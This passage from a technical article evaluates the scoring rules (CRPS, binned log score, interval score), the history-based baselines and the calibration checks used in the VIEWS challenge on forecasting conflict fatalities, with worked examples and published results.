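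There is a reasonable case for making no correction. The documentation of the scoringrules software package, on its page *Ensemble forecasts*, explains that users usually have to decide from the draws they receive, without knowing the distribution behind them. The software therefore scores the draws without correction by default. An aid agency that receives 15 draws of zero deaths gets no warning, however good the model that produced them. The fair version is suited to judging how good the model would be if it supplied unlimited draws.

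The VIEWS organisers' scoring program, *evaluate_submissions.py*, computes CRPS from the draws as submitted, with no correction for their number. The effect is negligible for the main models, which supply 1,000 draws, but one baseline has 108 draws and another only 12. If the 12 counts were independent draws from the right distribution, that baseline's CRPS would be 8.3% too high. In the 2020 results of Mittermaier and colleagues, it scored 0.1275 and their main model 0.1180, a gap of 8%. The counts are neither independent nor a perfect guide to the next year, so the real excess could be smaller or larger. It is still large enough that a narrow win over a 12-draw baseline does not show that the model has more information about conflict than the baseline.

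### The binned log score

The log score of a predictive distribution is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the number of deaths that occurred. Computing it from draws seldom works, because the score is infinite if no draw equals that number. Forecast B gives a 50% chance of 120 deaths, but none of its draws equals 101. If 101 people die, it gets the same infinite score as a forecast that gave no chance of any deaths.

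Hegre and colleagues make two changes. They sort death counts into 11 bins. Zero has a bin to itself, the next nine bins end at 2, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 deaths, and the last takes everything above 1,000. Then they add one invented draw, a pseudo-draw, to each bin, so that no bin is ever empty. If n of the M draws fall in the bin that contains the outcome,

Binned log score = −log₂[(n + 1) / (M + 11)].

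Forecast B has 500 of its 1,000 draws in the 101–250 bin, so an outcome of 101 deaths gets a probability of 501/1,011, or about 50%. If 30 people die instead, the probability is 1/1,011, because the bin containing 30 holds only its pseudo-draw.

The article gives the scores for these two cases as 0.702 and 6.92, calculated with natural logarithms. The formula and the tables of results use base 2, which gives 1.01 and 9.98. A reader who takes 6.92 for the worst possible score will therefore misjudge the scores in the tables. Multiplying a natural-log score by 1.44 converts it to base 2.

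Binning ignores differences inside a bin, so a forecast of 101 deaths gets full credit when 250 people die, and a forecast of 1,001 gets full credit when 20,000 do. The forecast of 101 gets no credit when 100 people die, because 100 is in the next bin down. The pseudo-draws limit how confident a forecast can be. Ten of them are in bins with deaths, so the organisers score every forecast as if it gave at least a 1% chance of violence, even for cells that have been quiet for decades. The pseudo-draws also weaken propriety a little. A forecaster who gives a bin less than about a 0.1% chance does better to leave it empty, because the organisers add a draw there anyway. Hegre and colleagues acknowledge that the adjusted score is not proper for exact death counts.

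### How the number of draws changes the log score

The 11 pseudo-draws have little effect on a forecast with 1,000 real draws, but they make up almost half the total when there are 12. Because of them, even a perfect forecast for a quiet month scores above zero, and the minimum score depends on the number of draws. If all 12 draws are zero, the forecast gives a quiet month a probability of 13/23, or 57%, and scores 0.82 when the month is quiet.

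| Number of draws | All draws zero, nobody dies | All draws zero, somebody dies |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.82 | 4.52 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 4.70 |
| 108 | 0.13 | 6.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.014 | 9.98 |

The organisers warn in a note in *evaluate_submissions.py* that log scores are comparable only between forecasts with equal numbers of draws, and their program converts every submission to 1,000 draws before computing them. Mittermaier and colleagues compared their model, which has 1,000 draws, with baselines that still had 12 and 108. This explains why, for the baseline that uses each cell's previous 12 months, Hegre and colleagues report a log score of 0.08 for 2018 and Mittermaier and colleagues report 0.86. The two papers agree on this baseline's CRPS and interval score in every year, to the two decimals that Hegre and colleagues print, so the forecasts are evidently the same.

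Almost all of the 0.86 comes from the pseudo-draws. If 1% of cell-months were violent, forecasting 12 zeros for every cell would also average 0.86 (0.99 × 0.82 + 0.01 × 4.52). Mittermaier and colleagues' model scored 0.068 that year, so it appears to beat the baseline more than twelvefold, but the true ratio is nearer 1.2 according to the organisers' figure. The same problem affects their country-by-country ranking of six forecasts, where the 12-draw baseline has an average rank of 5.88 on the log score. In a country with no deaths, the baseline would almost certainly finish last.

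The organisers' conversion to 1,000 draws also has a flaw. The program uses `scipy.signal.resample`, a function from the SciPy software library meant for signals such as sound waves. The function fits a smooth curve through the draws in the order they appear and takes 1,000 points along it. The curve passes through values that nobody forecast, and the program resets any negative values to zero.

The 2024 preprint of the challenge contains an example, though Hegre and colleagues use it to make a different point. The forecast is six draws: 0, 0, 0, 2, 11 and 4. None of them lies in the 6–10 bin, so an outcome of 10 deaths should get the worst score, 9.98. The preprint gives 2.46, because the curve passes through the bin as it rises to 11 and comes down again, which puts about 18% of the 1,000 new values there. Hegre and colleagues compare the 18% with an "exact" figure of one in six, but that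 is the share of draws in the 11–25 bin. Sorting the six draws from smallest to largest would change the 18% to about 16%, although the forecast would be the same.

The simplest fix would be to repeat each draw as often as needed, which leaves the forecast unchanged. The flaw matters little for teams that submitted 1,000 draws. It affects the short baselines more and may well help them. A cell with one month of 50 deaths and 11 quiet months gets some probability in every bin in between, so the score penalizes the baseline too little when violence is moderate. Part of the 0.08 may come from this smoothing.

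Correcting for the number of draws is harder for the log score than for CRPS. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014) derives a fair log score, but only for draws from a normal distribution, which death counts do not resemble. It also finds that, without a correction, small sets of draws get a better log score if they are too spread out and a better CRPS if they are too narrow. A team with few draws could therefore move up one ranking and down the other just by changing the spread of its draws.

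### The interval score

The third score uses only two numbers from the distribution, the ends of a prediction interval. For a 90% interval, the lower end L is the 5% quantile and the upper end U is the 95% quantile, so the forecaster expects the outcome to lie below L one time in 20 and above U one time in 20. The score is

The interval score for a 90% prediction interval from L to U is the interval's width, U − L, plus a penalty if the observed number of deaths, y, falls outside it. The penalty is 20 × (L − y) if y is below L and 20 × (y − U) if y is above U.

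If the outcome lies inside the interval, the score is the interval's width. If it lies outside, the score also includes a penalty of 20 times the distance to the nearest bound. The factor of 20 is 2 divided by 0.1, the chance of falling outside, and it makes the score proper for the two quantiles. Raising the upper bound U by one death adds 1 to the width but reduces the penalty by 20 if the outcome is above U. When U is in the right place, the chance of that is one in 20, so the expected score doesn't change.

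For a forecast with four draws, 0, 0, 4 and 10, the organisers interpolate between draws to find the quantiles, which gives L = 0 and U = 9.1. If 5 people die, the score is 9.1. If 15 die, it is 9.1 + 20 × 5.9 = 127.1. The preprint gives U as 8.2 in this example, but that is the 90% quantile, not the 95% quantile. The organisers took the score from the M4 competition, a large forecasting contest, and dropped a scaling step that they did not need. They chose a 90% interval because they found in simulations that 1,000 draws do not estimate the quantiles well for wider intervals.

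In most cell-months the interval is a single point. If a forecast puts the chance of any deaths below 5%, its 95% quantile is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The forecast then gets the same score as a flat forecast of no deaths, whether it puts the risk at 4% or zero, and whether it predicts ten deaths or 10,000 if violence occurs. If 101 people die, a forecast that gave this a 4% chance scores 2,020, the same as a forecast of zero. Forecast A, which gave it a 10% chance, has an interval from 0 to 101 and scores 101 whether no one dies or 101 people do.

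One of the baselines takes 1,000 random draws from the past 240 months, and never more than 1.9% of them are above zero. For each of the six years, Mittermaier and colleagues report identical interval scores for this baseline and the forecast of zero everywhere. An interval score can therefore distinguish between models only in cells where at least one of them puts the risk above 5%, and many early warnings would fall below that level.

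For a forecast of zero, the CRPS equals the observed number of deaths, y, and the interval score equals 20 × y. In 2018 this forecast scored 0.1444 on CRPS and 2.8883 on the interval score, and the country-month averages have the same ratio. A table that lists both scores for this benchmark therefore gives the average number of deaths twice, once multiplied by 20.

The number of draws also affects the score. Suppose a cell had 50 deaths in one of the past 12 months and none in the others. With 12 draws, interpolation puts the 95% quantile 45% of the way from 0 to 50, at 22.5. If each month appeared 100 times instead, the history and the stated probabilities would be the same, but the quantile would be 50. The score would then rise from 22.5 to 50 in a month with no deaths and fall from 572.5 to 50 in another month with 50 deaths.

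### Should only the probability of what happened count?

The log score is local, meaning it depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the actual number of deaths or, in the binned version, to the bin containing that number. CRPS depends on the whole distribution, including the probability given to death counts far from the outcome. Statisticians disagree about which approach is right, and the two scores can rank the same forecasts in opposite orders.

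| Outcome | Forecast | CRPS | Binned log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 95% none, 5% chance of 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.09 |
| Nobody dies | 80% none, 20% chance of 2 | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| 100 people die | 101 deaths, for certain | 1 | 9.98 |
| 100 people die | 98% none, 2% chance of 100 | 96 | 5.59 |

In the two quiet-month cases, the forecast with the 5% warning gave more probability to what happened, so it has the better log score. Its CRPS is 30 times worse because it allowed for a massacre that did not occur. Hegre and colleagues cite a 2021 article by Du, *Beyond strictly proper scoring rules*, which calls this feature of CRPS unfortunate and recommends reporting a local score beside it. Bernardo had made the argument in 1979, writing that a scientist should be judged on "the probability he attaches to a small interval containing the true value", a passage that Gneiting and Raftery quote.

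Gneiting and Raftery favour scores that give credit for being close, a property they call sensitivity to distance. The bottom half of the table supports this preference. A relief planner would much rather have the forecast of 101 deaths than the one that gave 100 deaths a 2% chance, yet the forecast of 101 gets the worst possible log score because 100 and 101 are in different bins. Wider or overlapping bins would only move the problem, as long as a forecast just outside the bin scores the same as one far outside it.

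Both scores are proper before binning, so over enough months a forecaster who reports the true distribution will have the best average on either. The dispute is about how to rank forecasts that are all somewhat wrong, and how quickly the better one pulls ahead. Suppose the forecast that gave a 5% chance of 1,000 deaths is accurate. Over many months it would average 47.5 on CRPS, compared with 50.0 for the forecast that expected at most two deaths. On the binned log score it would average 0.30, compared with 0.82. CRPS barely separates the two forecasts because most of both scores comes from the massacre, to which neither forecast gave a high probability. This is a good argument for also reporting a local score for rare, large events.

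Hegre and colleagues cite a 1969 proof by Winkler that, with more than two possible outcomes, the log score is the only proper score that is local, meaning that it depends solely on the probability given to what happened. They doubt that propriety matters much for a secondary score, since few entrants are likely to game it while CRPS decides the ranking. They are probably right about what entrants intend, but tuning a model on an improper score still favors the forecasts that score rewards, as with TADDA.

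The organisers' preprint also listed a quality called nearness, which applied to time and space as well as death counts. By this standard, predicting violence three months early is better than predicting it twelve months early, and a forecast 100 km off is better than one 1,000 km off. The published article leaves nearness out, and none of the three scores measures it across months or cells. If a team is certain that 100 people will die in one cell and they die in the next cell instead, its CRPS is 100 for the false alarm and another 100 for the miss. A team that forecast no deaths in either cell would do better, with a total of 100.

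## Baselines built from past violence

A CRPS of 0.13 for a year of cell-months could be good or poor, depending on what a simple baseline would have scored in the same year. The baselines in the VIEWS challenge are all built from the record of past deaths. They differ in how far back their data go and in whether they use data from one cell, its surroundings or the whole map.

### The recipes

Every rule uses data only up to the last month the organisers allow. PRIO's *prediction competition 2023*, the code repository for the challenge, sets that month as October 2017 for forecasts of 2018, and later test years follow the same pattern. Each rule makes one forecast per cell and repeats it for all twelve months, apart from differences between random draws.

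A hypothetical cell shows how far the rules diverge. It had 4 deaths in February, 20 in July, 3 in October and none in the other nine months, and its eight neighbours had no deaths all year.

| Baseline | Draws | Chance of any deaths in the example cell |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 1,000 zeros | 0 |
| Last value | 1,000 draws from a Poisson distribution with mean 3, the October count | 95% |
| Last 12 months | the cell's own 12 monthly counts | 25% |
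| Last 12 months with neighbours | 108 counts, from the cell and its eight neighbours | 2.8% |
| Last 240 months | 1,000 random draws from 20 years of counts | about 0.5% |

The organisers call the 12-month and 240-month rules "conflictology", after climatology in weather forecasting. The cell-level 12-month rule must use each cell's own counts, as Mittermaier and colleagues interpret it, because giving every cell its whole country's death toll would produce far worse scores than the published ones. However, the organisers' label for the rule ends in "country12", and Hegre and colleagues describe it as the past values of "the same country".

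The older "no change" forecast comes from the 2020–21 VIEWS competition, whose results appear in *United they stand*. It uses the same information as the last-value rule, without the Poisson spread. But that competition scored changes in logged deaths, and the logarithm limits the rule's largest errors. If 100,000 people die in the last known month and nobody dies afterwards, the no-change rule is wrong by 11.5 on the log scale, while the last-value rule is wrong by 100,000 deaths. Hegre and colleagues dropped the logarithm for the 2023/24 challenge because adding 1 to every count is arbitrary, and because they thought raw counts would better reward models that forecast above zero.

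### Whose 240 months?

The two main sources disagree about the 240-month rule. Hegre and colleagues write that it draws values from any country in the world and so gives every unit much the same forecast. Mittermaier and colleagues, who cite the organisers' benchmark script, write that it draws values from each cell's own history.

The published numbers fit pooling, because no list of draws from this rule has more than 1.9% non-zero values. If the rule used each cell's own history, lists for cells with more than four or five violent months in 20 years would tend to exceed 1.9%, and the test area includes places where wars lasted for years. Under pooling, 99.5% of the historical values are zero, so a list of 1,000 draws has 5 non-zero values on average. If the organisers drew a fresh list for every cell-month, the six test years would have 943,920 lists, and the highest number of non-zero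 values in any of them should be about 19, or 1.9%, by chance alone.

The organisers' wording is therefore probably right, with "any country" meaning any cell at this level. The distinction matters because a cell's own 20-year record would be the closest equivalent to the reference that weather forecasters use, and neither paper's tables include such a baseline.

### Scores by year

These are the average CRPS values for cell-months that Mittermaier and colleagues report, with six-year averages added. Lower is better.

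| Baseline | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.1444 | 0.1154 | 0.1319 | 0.9398 | 1.1375 | 0.2236 | 0.4488 |
| Last value | 0.3860 | 0.1442 | 0.1646 | 0.9703 | 1.4565 | 9.7500 | 2.1453 |
| Last 12 months | 0.1919 | 0.1184 | 0.1275 | 0.9302 | 1.1419 | 0.5237 | 0.5056 |
| With neighbours | 0.1473 | 0.1068 | 0.1230 | 0.9279 | 1.1311 | 0.2499 | 0.4477 |
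| Last 240 months | 0.1443 | 0.1154 | 0.1317 | 0.9396 | 1.1373 | 0.2234 | 0.4486 |

The best of the five beats "always zero" by a quarter of one percent. The other two scores, in the organisers' own figures, separate the rules more clearly:

| Score | Baseline | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binned log | Always zero | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
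| | Last value | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| | Last 12 months | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| | With neighbours | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| | Last 240 months | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Interval | Always zero | 2.89 | 2.31 | 2.64 | 18.80 | 22.75 | 4.47 | 8.98 |
| | Last value | 7.15 | 2.62 | 2.99 | 19.08 | 28.53 | 193.97 | 42.39 |
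| | Last 12 months | 2.83 | 1.89 | 2.07 | 17.87 | 22.28 | 13.22 | 10.03 |
| | With neighbours | 3.06 | 1.88 | 2.12 | 18.11 | 22.48 | 4.03 | 8.61 |
| | Last 240 months | 2.89 | 2.31 | 2.64 | 18.80 | 22.75 | 4.47 | 8.98 |

The two rules that use recent local history have the best log scores every year, although the organisers expanded short lists to 1,000 draws, which may make these rules look slightly better than they are.

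Why is zero so hard to beat on CRPS? Suppose that in any month a cell has either no deaths or c deaths, that the true chance of c deaths is p, and that a baseline puts it at q. The expected CRPS of the baseline is

c × [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = c × (p − 2pq + q²).

The forecast of zero has an expected score of c × p, so the baseline beats it only if q is less than 2p, or less than twice the true risk. Even a forecaster who knows p exactly improves on the score of the zero forecast by only a fraction p.

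The last-value rule gives a probability close to 1 that October's violence will continue, so it scores better than a forecast of zero only if that violence recurs in more than half of the following months. The 12-month rule gives a cell with one violent month in twelve a risk of 8.3%, which scores better than zero only if the true risk is above 4.2%. Many such cells fall below that threshold because wars wind down and fronts move. Hegre and colleagues note that deaths were falling from 2014 to 2019, which helps explain why rules based on violence up to 2018 predicted too much of it.

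Adding the neighbours reduces the penalty for a false alarm. If a cell had c deaths in one month and the whole area is then quiet, the 12-month rule's penalty is c/144 in each later month. With neighbours, the forecasts for nine cells each include a 1 in 108 chance of c deaths, and their combined penalty is 9 × c/108², or c/1,296, a ninth as much. Adding neighbours also helps forecast some violence that moves to an adjacent cell. In 2019 and 2020, the rule with neighbours scored about 7% better than always forecasting zero deaths, but it scored 2% worse in 2018 and 12% worse in 2023.

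Country-months have far fewer zeros than cell-months, and recent history is more useful for forecasting them. *Predicting Fatalities with Pre-trained Temporal Transformers* (Macis, Tagliapietra and colleagues, 2024) lists the same baselines for countries. In 2019 the 12-month rule scored 9.1 and the forecast of zero scored 23.0. Over all six years the 12-month rule was 13% better than the forecast of zero for countries but 13% worse for cells.

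### One cell in October 2022

The last-value rule scored 9.75 in 2023, more than 40 times the score for always forecasting zero, and nearly all of that comes from one cell. The published accounts don't identify the cell, but the size of its error can be estimated from the scores. Mittermaier and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 9.78 for the rule that year and a mean squared error of 1,134,237. The largest error in any set is at least the mean squared error divided by the mean absolute error, which here is about 116,000 deaths. The rule repeats its forecast twelve times, so if few people died in that cell in 2023, the mean squared error limits the forecast to at most about 122,000 deaths.

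UCDP must have recorded between 116,000 and 122,000 deaths in a single cell in October 2022, about two-thirds of all the deaths in the test area that year. The rule then forecast the same toll for that cell, to within a few hundred deaths, for every month of 2023. Without that cell, the rule would have scored about 0.5, still twice as bad as forecasting zero deaths.

The cell is almost certainly in Ethiopia, which had the deadliest fighting of the period inside the test area. A truce ended the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region in November 2022, so the rule projected the war's worst month into the first year after the truce. Coding may also partly explain the concentration in one cell, since UCDP's coders put all the deaths at one point when their sources name only a province.

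The same cell-month explains why all the baselines have similar scores in 2022. None of them predicted it, so each had an error of roughly 120,000 deaths there, which contributed at least 0.75 to a total score of about 1.14. Their forecasts for the rest of the map could affect only the remainder. The squared error of the all-zero forecast implies a similar month in 2021, with between 87,000 and 113,000 deaths in one cell.

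The 12-month rule also scored poorly in 2023, at 0.52. One draw of 120,000 in a list of twelve would account for only about 0.06 of that. The rest would fit if the 2021 month was in the same cell and fell in November or December, which would keep it inside the rule's window. Two such draws out of twelve would add about 0.24.

### Climatology

Weather forecasters have long compared their forecasts with rules like these. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, an Australian guide to scoring weather forecasts, lists random chance, persistence and climatology as the usual references. Persistence, like the last-value rule, assumes that the latest observations will continue. Climatology forecasts what is normal for the place and season, which the US Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* defines as the 30-year average of whatever is being forecast. Hegre and colleagues trace the use of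 a whole historical distribution as a benchmark to a 1984 article by Murphy and Winkler.

A 30-year baseline works for rainfall because the climate of a place changes slowly. Conflict is less stable, and a cell that was peaceful for 20 years may now be on a front line. A 12-month baseline is a compromise between persistence and climatology, long enough to include some quiet months and short enough to reflect the current war.

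The choice of which places to average over is just as important. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands where the best anyone can do to forecast the weather is to draw at random from each island's usual temperatures. Temperatures average α above zero on one island and α below zero on the other, with a standard deviation of 1 on both, and the event to forecast is a temperature above zero. Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days on each island, gave each day a forecast of 100 random draws, and expected no skill. But when they pooled the islands and used the average event frequency of 50% as the reference, the Brier skill score and the skill score based on the ROC area were both positive, and both rose as α increased.

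The size of the effect is easy to derive. Let p_i be the base rate of place i and p̄ the average over all places. Forecasting p̄ everywhere has an expected Brier score of p̄(1 − p̄). Forecasting each place's own rate scores the average of p_i(1 − p_i). The difference between them is the variance of the p_i, so

Apparent skill = variance of the local base rates / [p̄(1 − p̄)].

When α = 1, the event has a probability of 84% on one island and 16% on the other, and the formula gives a skill of 47% to a forecaster with no forecasting ability.

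Conflict is an extreme case because violence is so unevenly spread. In the earlier worked example, 100 cell-months had a 50% risk, 9,900 had a risk of about half a percent, and the model showed 24% skill over the base rate. The formula gives the same 24% if those 100 cell-months belong to the same few places every year. All of the model's skill, and its ROC area of 0.75, could then come from knowing where violence is usual. That knowledge has some value, but anyone with a map of last year's violence already has it. The same problem applies to CRPS, which is a sum of Brier scores.

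The distortion is also large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras computed the equitable threat score, a skill measure for yes-or-no forecasts, for 25 winters of forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day at locations across the United States. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled all locations, but about 0.28 when they grouped locations into six classes by how often such rain falls there and averaged the class scores.

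In Hamill and Juras's second simulation, forecasts were worthless on one island and good on the other. When they made temperatures more variable on the island with good forecasts, so that the event became common there, that island supplied more than 98% of the correct warnings and the pooled score moved close to that island's score. A pooled conflict score likewise mostly reflects forecasts for the few places with frequent fighting.

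### What this means for choosing a baseline

Of the remedies Hamill and Juras suggest, only one transfers easily to cell-months, which is to compute skill separately for each group of places with similar base rates and then average. The groups can't be single cells, because the local reference gets a perfect score in a cell with no deaths, and computing skill then means dividing by zero. They also suggest changing the event to exceeding a local percentile, such as the 95th, so that every place has the same base rate. For most cells that percentile is zero deaths, so the event is again whether anyone dies.

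The remaining option is to score a local reference in every cell, average those scores over the whole map, and take the ratio only at the end. Forecasting the local rate then gets zero skill by construction, and a model gains skill only if it predicts better than the local rate. Hamill and Juras recommend first running this climatological forecast through the same program to confirm that it shows no skill.

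By this test, both "always zero" and the pooled 240-month rule are the wrong kind of baseline. They contain no information about place, so a model can beat them just by learning where violence tends to occur. The 12-month rules already include that information, so a model has to beat them in other ways, such as better timing, better estimates of size or warnings for places that were quiet.

But a local baseline can still be a poor one. In 2023, a forecast of zero everywhere had 57% skill over the 12-month rule (1 − 0.2236/0.5237) and 98% over the last-value rule, though it takes no skill to make. Evaluators should therefore report a model against at least two baselines, the forecast of zero and the best local rule. For CRPS, the local rule should be the one with neighbours, since it is the only local rule here with a better six-year average than the zero forecast. For the log score, either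 12-month rule will do, but the evaluator should give it and the model the same number of draws.

### How much tuning is fair?

No one has shown that twelve months is the best length of history to use. Bracher and colleagues used nine months in their test on African countries. A baseline built from a longer history would be less affected by a single terrible month but would adjust more slowly to a new war. A baseline could also give neighbouring cells less weight than the cell itself. These choices all affect how large a model's gain over the baseline appears.

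Some entrants to the challenge did more tuning by country. Drauz and Becker took evenly spaced quantiles of each country's recent death counts and chose the number of past months separately for every country and lead time. Bodentien and Rüter fitted a negative binomial distribution, which is often used for counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, to a period of past data whose length also differed by country. Both methods used only a country's own past deaths, but they competed as models rather than serving as baselines.

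There is a good argument for tuning the baseline too. Modellers search through many algorithms and settings, so if they compare the best one with an untuned rule, the model's measured advantage includes the benefit of that search. Mittermaier and colleagues, for instance, tuned their models for each lead time on data up to October 2017. A tuned baseline would give a fairer picture of what the extra inputs and algorithms add.

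The main argument against heavily tuning a baseline is that different papers can no longer use it as a shared, fixed reference. Tuning also picks up noise. A country with a long war has enough months of data to choose a window length, but a typical cell has no recorded deaths, so any window fits it equally well. Even for large regions, past scores are an unreliable guide to which model will do best next. When Mittermaier and colleagues used earlier scores to choose between regional and area-wide models, one or two years of scores led to worse choices than three, and five years did not noticeably improve on three. They attribute this to large swings in performance from year to year.

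For cells, a reasonable compromise would be to tune two or three settings for the whole map, such as the length of history and the weight given to neighbouring cells. These would be tuned on months before the first test year and then kept fixed. The tuning should use the same score that ranks the models, since CRPS and the log score reward different amounts of caution.

The challenge began with the weaker rules, among them "always zero" and the last value. The organisers added the two 12-month rules later, on the advice of the scoring committee, and marked them "post-hoc". They decided not to hold entrants to rules that had not been public from the start. They credit Drauz and Becker with first using the idea behind the 12-month rules in the field.

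This was fair to the teams, but it made the official baselines for 2018 to 2023 easier to beat than the best simple rules available. A smaller concern is that a baseline added after the outcomes are known could be too strong, because whoever adds it can pick one that happens to do well. A window of exactly one year leaves little room for that. Neither concern applies to the true-future test, since the organisers had described both rules by the time it began in July 2024. In February 2025, with some of those months already scored, PRIO reported that conflictology was leading the rankings for both countries and cells.

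## Checking calibration when almost every outcome is zero

A forecast's average score combines calibration, which is how well its probabilities match the frequency of violence, with how well it separates dangerous cells from quiet ones. Some users depend on calibration. For example, an aid agency might act whenever the stated risk exceeds 2%. If the cells that a model puts at 1% turn violent 4% of the time, the agency will fail to act in places where it should, even if the model beats every baseline on CRPS.

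### Reliability diagrams

The standard way to check the calibration of yes-or-no forecasts is a reliability diagram, which plots the observed frequency of an event against the stated probability. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie on or near the diagonal. Most models produce thousands of different probabilities, so evaluators sort the forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and plot one point per bin.

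Equal-width bins can hide large calibration errors in cell-month forecasts, because nearly all the forecasts fall into the lowest bin. For example, a model might give 140,000 cell-months a 0.5% chance of violence and another 10,000 a 2% chance. If violence occurs in 140 of the first group (0.1%) and 760 of the second (7.6%), the model overstates the risk fivefold in the quieter group and understates it almost fourfold in the more dangerous one. But its forecasts imply 700 + 200 = 900 violent cell-months in the lowest bin, and 900 occurred, so the bin's point lies on the diagonal of the reliability diagram.

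Bins with equal numbers of forecasts are only a partial solution. With ten such bins, each would hold 15,732 cell-months for one year of the test area, but only 1,200 to 1,700 cell-months a year are violent. The top bin would therefore contain nearly every place where violence is likely, and it would average forecasts of 2% with forecasts of 80%.

The choice of bins also affects the picture in data with far more balanced outcomes. Dimitriadis and colleagues drew the diagram for 86 daily rain forecasts in Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins, and got three very different curves. In 2020 they proposed replacing the bins with isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. The method, known as the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, works as follows:

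1. Sort the cases by stated probability and write down each outcome as 0 or 1.
2. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, replace both with their average.
3. Repeat, averaging over whole groups where necessary, until the values never fall.

For example, six cases with stated risks of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 40% might have the outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. The algorithm merges only the first 1 and the two zeros after it, which form a group with a frequency of one third. The result is 0, 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1. Each flat stretch of the curve serves as a bin, and the data determine where it starts and ends.

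In simulations by Dimitriadis and colleagues, this method estimated the true frequencies more accurately than 5, 10 or 50 fixed bins, or bins with equal numbers of forecasts, at every sample size. Its advantage was largest when the forecasts had an uneven distribution and many different values, as conflict forecasts do. A diagram for cell-months still needs logarithmic axes, or nearly all the forecasts would be crowded into one corner.

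Dimitriadis and colleagues also draw bands around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated forecast could stray from it by chance. They caution that the bands assume independent, or at least exchangeable, cases. Cells in the same war turn violent together, so the bands would be too narrow for conflict data.

### Splitting the Brier score

The quantities in a reliability diagram also appear in the Brier score. Sort the cell-months into groups that share a stated probability. Group j has n_j cell-months and a stated probability z_j, and a share f_j of them turn violent. The squared errors in the group add up to

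n_j f_j (1 − z_j)² + n_j (1 − f_j) z_j² = n_j (z_j − f_j)² + n_j f_j (1 − f_j).

Now let n be the total number of cell-months and ȳ the share of all of them that turn violent. The average of f_j(1 − f_j), weighted by group size, equals ȳ(1 − ȳ) minus the variance of the f_j around ȳ. So

Brier score = (1/n) Σ n_j (z_j − f_j)² − (1/n) Σ n_j (f_j − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

The sum with (z_j − f_j)² is the miscalibration, the average squared distance of the points from the diagonal. The sum with (f_j − ȳ)² is the discrimination, which is large when the forecasts separate places with different frequencies of violence. The remaining term, the uncertainty, depends only on how common violence is.

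The earlier example of 10,000 cell-months, 100 of them violent, shows the size of each term. The model forecast a probability of 0.5 for 100 cell-months, half of which were violent, and 0.005 for the rest. All values below are in thousandths.

| Forecast | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.00 | 2.43 | 9.90 | 7.47 |
| Same order, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 | 39.23 | 2.43 | 9.90 | 46.70 |
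| Model with 0.005 cut to zero | 0.03 | 2.43 | 9.90 | 7.50 |
| 1% everywhere (base rate) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.90 | 9.90 |
| "Never" everywhere | 0.10 | 0.00 | 9.90 | 10.00 |

Changing the probabilities without changing their order adds miscalibration but does not affect discrimination. The third row is more worrying for conflict forecasters. That forecast assigns zero probability of violence to 9,900 cell-months that contain half of all the violence, yet its miscalibration is 0.03 thousandths, less than half a percent of its score. A small miscalibration term in the Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a model's low probabilities are right.

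An evaluator can split other proper scores in the same way. Dimitriadis and colleagues replace each stated probability with the value that isotonic regression assigns to it. Miscalibration is the original score minus the score of these recalibrated probabilities, and discrimination is the base rate's score minus the recalibrated score. With the log score, the miscalibration in the third row is infinite. CRPS for death counts is a sum of Brier scores, one for each threshold, so an evaluator can split the Brier score at each threshold and add up the terms.

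The older formula, which groups identical forecasts, is uninformative when a model never gives the same probability twice. Every cell-month is then its own group, and, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains, miscalibration equals the whole Brier score and discrimination equals the uncertainty. Binning restores a meaningful split, but the split is exact only for the binned forecasts, in which each bin's average replaces the original probabilities. Isotonic regression avoids the problem, but it fits the recalibrated values to the same outcomes used to score them, so even a well-calibrated model will usually show a little miscalibration.

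The rain forecasts for Niamey show why the split is useful. The European weather centre's forecasts, from a set of 52 simulations, had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from stating the average frequency of rain every day. A climatological reference forecast scored 0.234. The European forecasts discriminated better between wet and dry days than the reference did (0.044 against 0.032), but their miscalibration of 0.066 outweighed that advantage. A forecaster can often correct miscalibration afterwards by adjusting the probabilities, but this does not improve discrimination.

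### The probability integral transform

For a forecast of the number of deaths, the usual check is the probability integral transform (PIT). This is the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome or anything lower, written F(y), where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and y is the outcome. For a continuous outcome such as temperature, the PIT values of calibrated forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat.

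According to *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, a U-shaped histogram means that the forecast distributions are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means that they are too wide. If the bars rise towards the right, the outcomes keep landing high in the distributions, so the forecasts are too low.

The probability integral transform (PIT) breaks down for counts. If a forecast gives a 99% chance of no deaths and nobody dies, the PIT is F(0) = 0.99, the lowest value it can take. Even if every forecast is right, nearly all the values for quiet cells pile up at the right end of the histogram, which makes the forecasts look far too low.

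One repair is to add a random number. Let v be a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each case. The randomised PIT, which *A Bayesian mixture model for Poisson network autoregression* uses to check forecasts of counts, is

u = F(y − 1) + v × [F(y) − F(y − 1)].

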